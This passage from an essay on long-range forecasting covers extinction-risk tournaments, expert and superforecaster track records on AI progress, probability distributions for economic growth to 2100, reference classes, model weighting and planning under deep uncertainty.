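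The advantage fades with time. About half of the people alive in 2000 had been born since 1975, so a forecast made 25 years earlier had to guess at their births. In a forecast a century ahead, almost everyone counted is not yet born, and neither are most of their parents. This is why the UN could sharply raise its estimate of the chance that population peaks this century within a decade. Its forecasters had changed their minds about future birth rates, though they had learned little new about the people already alive.

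This suggests that forecasters can do well over a few decades if most of what they are counting already exists and changes slowly, as with population, or if only a few candidates could cause the event and the preparations take years, as with nuclear weapons. World output only partly meets these conditions. Buildings, skills and institutions last for decades, which keeps growth from changing much in an ordinary year. But nobody can count the inventions of 2050 in advance, and an invention that changes the growth rate would make a trend-based forecast wrong for every year after it.

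### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about the most extreme outcomes of the century. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read other teams' arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Because nobody could check the forecasts for 2100, the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would say, and gave prizes for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

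They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These were the final median estimates, and the last row includes only AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

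Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Tetlock and others then ran a smaller experiment, described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical spent about two months working through their disagreement. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, so events in the next few years were unlikely to settle it.

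We can't expect scoring to settle it either. If humanity is extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity is still here, someone who gave extinction a 1% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0001 on that question, and someone who gave it 6% will have 0.0036. Such a small difference on one question can't show which of them had better judgement.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

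Most of the questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where many superforecasters first stood out, looked only one to six months ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists what the best forecasters had in common, including intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, good teams, and more time spent thinking about and updating their forecasts. Intelligence and open-mindedness should help over any time horizon. But frequent updating works well on six-month questions because relevant news keeps arriving and forecasters soon learn the answer, which they may never do for a question about 2100.

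By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score the tournament's shorter-term questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. It did so that July. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

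The four questions are not fully independent, since one general advance in AI could improve the results on all of them. The participants also didn't underestimate every technology, as they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did. But in 2026 the institute again found signs that experts were too cautious about AI. It compared recent benchmark results with forecasts from a panel of specialists it surveys regularly, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

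This is a reason to expect AI to improve somewhat faster than such panels predict, and to trust the experts a little more than the superforecasters on how soon AI will pass particular tests. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI will cause explosive growth or extinction, because people can agree about test results and still disagree about what follows from them. In the tournament, participants who had done better on the short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the others.

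Tetlock and colleagues found something similar among earlier forecasters. In 1997 they asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better over the first 25 years because nobody used a nuclear weapon. Their record doesn't help us choose between the two groups' forecasts for the next 75 years, since those forecasts were nearly the same.

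Their better scores also depend on the single fact that no nuclear war broke out before 2007. If one had, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score than the others on the ten- and 25-year questions (0.85 compared with 0.73), and the same forecasts would have looked complacent. On the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, the specialists' advantage came from forecasts about many countries, and they kept it when Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had built a bomb.

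Short-range accuracy is therefore some evidence of who to trust on the same subject a decade or two later. In Tetlock's study, accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear weapons, where the specialists had an edge from the start, than on borders, where they had none. Someone who has forecast AI test results well for several years will probably forecast the next few years of results better than someone who hasn't. No forecaster has a comparable record on events that have never happened, such as human extinction.

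## Can a probability be put on something without precedent?

Economists publish probabilities for growth to 2100 and beyond. Governments need them for climate policy, because carbon dioxide emitted today will do harm for centuries, and the cost of that harm depends partly on how rich future generations are. From 2010 the US government relied on five fixed scenarios for population, output and emissions. Critics thought these did not cover the real range of uncertainty, as *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* recounts. Several teams have since replaced such scenarios with full probability distributions.

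### Distributions for growth to 2100

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, compared a survey of economists with a statistical estimate. They put median growth in world output per person at 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, growth has a 90% chance of averaging between 0.3% and 3.9% a year.

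That was a much wider range than climate researchers had been using. In a university press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), Nordhaus concluded that "prospects are good, but uncertainties are much greater than people realize." But the survey had shown its economists growth rates only for 1900 to 2000.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, though before 1950 they had figures for at most 52 of them. They ignored fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which reduced each country's record to 17 numbers or fewer. In their model, each country drifts slowly around a shared growth path, which is tied to the average of the rich countries.

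Their median forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, with a 67% chance that the average rate will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Compounding makes that a wide range. After a hundred years, people would be three times as rich as today at the bottom of it and nineteen times as rich at the top.

The width of the forecast range depends heavily on how much the growth rate of the common path changes from one generation to the next. Müller and colleagues had to choose a plausible range for the size of these changes before they looked at the data, and the data barely altered it because a 118-year record contains few such changes. They acknowledge that others might choose differently. Assuming larger changes widens the forecast and also lowers its median, because growth in rich countries had been slowing for 25 years when the data ended.

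They also fitted the model to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and compared its forecasts with what followed. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably accurate. Those from 1977 were too optimistic: about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of the forecast range relative to the common path. With 113 countries, this is a useful test of how countries move relative to one another, but it tests the world's growth rate poorly because it provides only six overlapping forecasts of that rate.

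Rennert, Prest and colleagues needed projections to 2300 for *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021). They used futures simulated by Müller and colleagues and, in 2019 and 2020, surveyed ten economists, including Acemoglu, Gordon and Jones. Nine of the ten answered eleven test questions with known answers, and the team gave more weight to economists whose ranges proved accurate. Together, the economists gave a 1% chance to average growth per person above 4.4% a year and a 1% chance to growth below −0.6%.

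Rennert and colleagues then capped the most extreme simulated futures. For each length of time, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth any country had sustained. Over fifty years, these were 7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. No country had exceeded 3% a year over a hundred years, so they used a higher limit of 5.1% from the economists' survey. Growth of 5.1% a year for a century multiplies income by about 145. An economy growing at 30% a year would do the same in 19 years.

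The caps affected less than 1% of the simulated values at each end. They make sense for estimating the cost of carbon, because a few simulated worlds with average incomes above $10 billion per person could otherwise distort the results. But Rennert and colleagues justified the caps partly on the grounds that the historical record contains no such growth, so their projections can't be evidence about whether something unprecedented will happen.

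### How the distributions exclude explosion and collapse

Suppose that output per person grows by 2% a year until 2070 and by 30% a year from then until 2100. Average growth from 2010 to 2100 would be 10.6% a year. A bell curve with Christensen and colleagues' median and standard deviation gives a chance of less than 1 in 100 trillion that the average would be that high. If the 30% growth began only in 2090, the average would be 4.8%, and the chance of at least that much growth would be about 0.7%. Most of that 0.7% would come from scenarios in which growth is fast but steady.

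The same curve gives a chance of about 0.5% that income per person in 2100 will be at most half its 2010 level. Output per person is also a poor measure of collapse. It can rise after a plague, as it probably did after the Black Death, and it is undefined if everyone is dead.

Statistical methods of this kind usually assume that growth keeps behaving as it did during the years in the data. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, assume that changes in growth follow no lasting trend, although they allow average growth to drift slowly. That assumption has worked well over the past century, but it would have worked badly for someone in 1700, who would have had no reason to expect growth of 2% a year.

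The tiny probabilities from the bell curve, like Roodman's 1 in $10^{69}$ chance of no explosion, hold only if the model behind them is right. Roodman notes that the shaded ranges in his chart of simulated futures include the randomness of history and the uncertainty in his estimated constants, but not uncertainty about whether his equation has the correct structure. Uncertainty about the structure matters most when forecasting something unprecedented.

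### Three base rates for one century

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an event happened. To find one, a forecaster has to decide which cases count as similar, and different choices can give completely different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Müller and colleagues met a mild version of this problem with South Korea. When they forecast its income from its own record alone, their median forecast was that South Koreans would be more than six times as rich as Americans in a hundred years. When they used the records of all 113 countries, they forecast that South Korea's growth would slow towards the common path. The second forecast is easy to prefer because other countries have also grown fast for a while and then slowed down. A forecast for the world economy can't draw on other cases in this way, because there is only one world economy.

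Someone estimating the chance of an explosion could start from any of these classes. The table gives the simple share for each class and the estimate from Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a small sample never produces 0% or 100%.

| Reference class | Cases | How many sped up | Simple share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty economies already rich in 1950, followed to the present | 20 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
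| All centuries since 10,000 BCE | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Growth modes before the present one | 2 | 2 | 100% | 75% |

The event differs slightly from row to row. For the rich economies, speeding up means growth of 30% a year, while in the other rows it means a shift to a much faster mode, which might still fall short of 30%. The growth-mode row also has no time limit, so it can be read as a forecast for this century only if modes end after output has grown a few hundredfold, as Hanson suggested. The twenty rich economies trade with one another and share technology, so they are closer to one case than to twenty. If we count them as one, Laplace's rule gives 33%.

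The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. That favours the rich economies, whose national accounts are much better than any estimate for the Stone Age. But it also favours whatever has been normal since people began to keep good statistics, so a forecaster who follows it will miss rare changes. Checking which class would have worked best in the past does not settle the choice either, because recent decades have been the best guide for most of the time since 1900 but were the worst just before growth sped up.

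Collecting more data can make the estimate within a reference class more precise, but it can't show that the class is the right one. Judging that requires a view about causes. People did all the research in the rich economies after 1950, so those economies are a good comparison if people will go on doing most of it, but would mislead if machines take over the research. Forecasting collapse raises the same difficulty, because the reference class could be premodern states or the world economy.

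### Weighing models that disagree

Instead of choosing one model, a forecaster can give each a weight and average their answers. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives the event a probability $p_i$, the combined probability is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Model | Weight | Chance of an explosion by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as it has since 1950 | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points |
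| Machines gradually take over most tasks | 15% | 20% | 3.00 points |
| Output follows an accelerating curve | 5% | 95% | 4.75 points |
| Combined | 100% | | 8.55% |

The combined chance is about 8.6%, and more than half of it comes from the accelerating curve, which the forecaster considers least likely to be right. Cutting the curve's weight from 5% to 1% and giving the difference to steady growth lowers the total to 4.8%. Raising the weight to 10% and taking the difference from steady growth increases the total to 13.3%. The total depends mostly on this weight, but few people can tell whether they believe something at 1%, 5% or 10%. By comparison, refining the steady-growth model so that its estimate fell from 1% to 0.5% would lower the total by only 0.4 points.

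When models make different predictions about things we have already observed, we can give more weight to those that did better. Low growth since 1990, for example, counts against the accelerating curve. But a model in which growth is steady until machines can do most jobs, and then explodes, fits the past 75 years exactly as well as one in which growth stays steady forever, so the weights on those two have to come from judgement about machines.

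Rennert and colleagues' method of weighting experts has the same limitation. Nine economists' accuracy scores ran from 0.0003 to 0.71 (higher is better), and the team showed that chance could not easily explain the worst scores. Weighting the economists by performance also gave narrower ranges than weighting them equally, without losing accuracy. But the test questions had known answers, so the scores measure how well each economist judges ordinary economic uncertainty, and someone could score very well without having any particular insight into explosive growth.

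The average also leaves out models that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can set aside some weight for them, but then has to guess what probability they would give.

### Are there uncertainties without numbers?

Some economists would object to putting a probability on something without precedent. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A person starting a new kind of business has no such experience. Knight accepted that business people still form opinions about their chances, but thought it misleading to treat those opinions as if they were measured like the share of bottles that burst.

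John Maynard Keynes published a treatise on probability in the same year, in which he argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some can't even be ranked against each other. In 1937 he gave examples, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases: "We simply do not know." An economic explosion or a permanent collapse seems to fit his description even better, because wars and copper prices at least have a long history.

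Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people have to act anyway. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on food stores that would prevent $500 billion of losses if civilisation collapsed. If it cares only about expected losses, it should build the stores only when the chance of collapse is above 0.2%. Officials who refuse to estimate the chance still have to decide whether to build, so they act as if it were above or below 0.2%. Stating an estimate lets other people check whether it is consistent with the government's other decisions. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who criticised Keynes's treatise, proposed in the 1920s to measure beliefs by the bets people would accept. A person whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

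This is a strong argument against refusing to think about probabilities, but it proves less than it seems to. The government's decision shows only whether it puts the probability above or below 0.2%, and only if we already know how it values the losses. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that sensible people may not act on any single probability. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think fewer than 30 are yellow. They can't be right about both, because the black and yellow balls add up to 60.

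Bayesians regard these choices as a mistake, while Knight's followers see a reasonable preference for known odds. One compromise is to give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 15% for an explosion. A range better reflects how little we know, but it may not settle a decision. If an action is worth taking only when the chance is above 5%, someone with that range still needs another rule to decide.

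Keynes conceded that the need to act forces people to behave as if they had made a proper calculation, so the two sides agree more about decisions than about what the numbers mean. A 10% chance in roulette also differs in practice from a 10% chance of an explosion. Watching a fair wheel for another hour shouldn't change the first estimate, but five more years of evidence about AI could reasonably move the second to 2% or 40%. A forecaster who gives only the 10% leaves this out, and it affects how much we should spend on better evidence and how willing we should be to make commitments we can't undo.

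### Semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to derive a starting probability from very little information. He applied this method to the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, which many models of an explosion require. He called the results semi-informative priors because they use some facts about a research goal, such as when people began to pursue it, but ignore how close researchers now seem to reaching it.

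In its simplest form, the method treats every year of research as one attempt. Suppose that we would have given the first year a 1 in $N$ chance of success. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$P = \frac{m}{N - 1 + n + m}$$

Each year of failure makes success in the next year a little less likely, because it suggests that the goal is hard. Davidson counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2026, there had been 70 years without success, and 74 remained until 2100.

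| Chance in the first year | Chance of success between 2026 and 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |

A first-year chance of 1 in 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting $N$ to 1 gives Gott's rule. Davidson thought both were far too optimistic about the first year, since hardly any ambitious research goal is achieved so quickly. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 in the middle, based partly on how often researchers had achieved other ambitious goals.

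The method rules out near-certainty in either direction, and people who disagree can see which input they disagree about. But it still has the reference class problem, because the choice of $N$ depends on which other goals are comparable. Davidson also considered counting attempts by researchers' work or by growth in computing power instead of by time. Both have risen quickly, so these versions put more of the attempts in the near future.

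The result is also only a starting point. It would be 17% whether AI had made no progress since 1956 or had nearly reached the goal. Someone who uses it as a forecast in 2026 ignores most of the relevant evidence.

### Working without a single number

Splitting a question into steps is often the easiest way to improve an estimate. Davidson, for example, estimated the arrival of AI separately from its effect on growth. Two people who both give an explosion a 10% chance may disagree completely about the steps, and splitting the question shows where evidence would help.

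But small errors in the estimates compound. Five steps at 90% each give a total of 59%, while five at 70% give 17%. People also tend to list the steps of one route and forget that there may be others, which can make the total too low. An explosion, for example, might not need AI that can do every task. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the same breakthrough would make several steps easier, multiplying separate estimates will understate the chance.

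Conditional forecasts leave out the most speculative step, which is estimating how likely the condition is. Experts in a 2026 survey expected US growth to rise to about 4% a year by 2050 if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. A conditional forecast is more informative for a government than a single growth forecast that mixes worlds with and without such AI. But it doesn't help the government decide how much to prepare for the condition, and nobody can score it if the condition never comes about. It also doesn't show what would happen if a government brought the condition about, because a world where AI advances quickly on its own may differ in many other ways from one where a government speeds it up.

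A forecaster can revise the estimate as early indicators come in. Suppose growth is still about 3% in 2030, and that the invented models gave this a 95% chance under steady growth, 80% under gradual automation and 20% under the accelerating curve. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the chance it gave this outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives about 85%, 13% and 1%. If the models' own estimates for 2100 stay the same, the combined chance of an explosion falls from 8.6% to 4.6%.

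For this to work, forecasters have to write down beforehand what each model predicts, because otherwise they can explain any surprise afterwards. Even then, by the time an indicator is clear, it may be too late to act. The method therefore works better for stagnation, which develops over decades, than for a nuclear war, which could begin within a day.

A government can also look for plans that work tolerably well in several futures, without deciding how likely each one is. Suppose state pensions cost 10% of national output today, and the government promises to raise the total by 2% a year. If output grows at 2%, the share stays at 10%. If output grows by only 0.5%, pensions will take 21% of it after fifty years. If output grows by 30% a year, the share falls below 1% within a decade, while everyone else gets much richer. If the government instead promises pensioners 10% of output, the system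 is affordable at any growth rate.

That plan also has drawbacks. Pensioners can't know what their income will be, even if growth turns out to be perfectly steady, and a fixed share of output would provide little after a collapse. The plan still depends on probabilities, because nobody can prepare for every possible future and someone has to decide which ones are likely enough to include. A planner who includes stagnation but leaves out an alien invasion has judged their probabilities, even without writing down a number.
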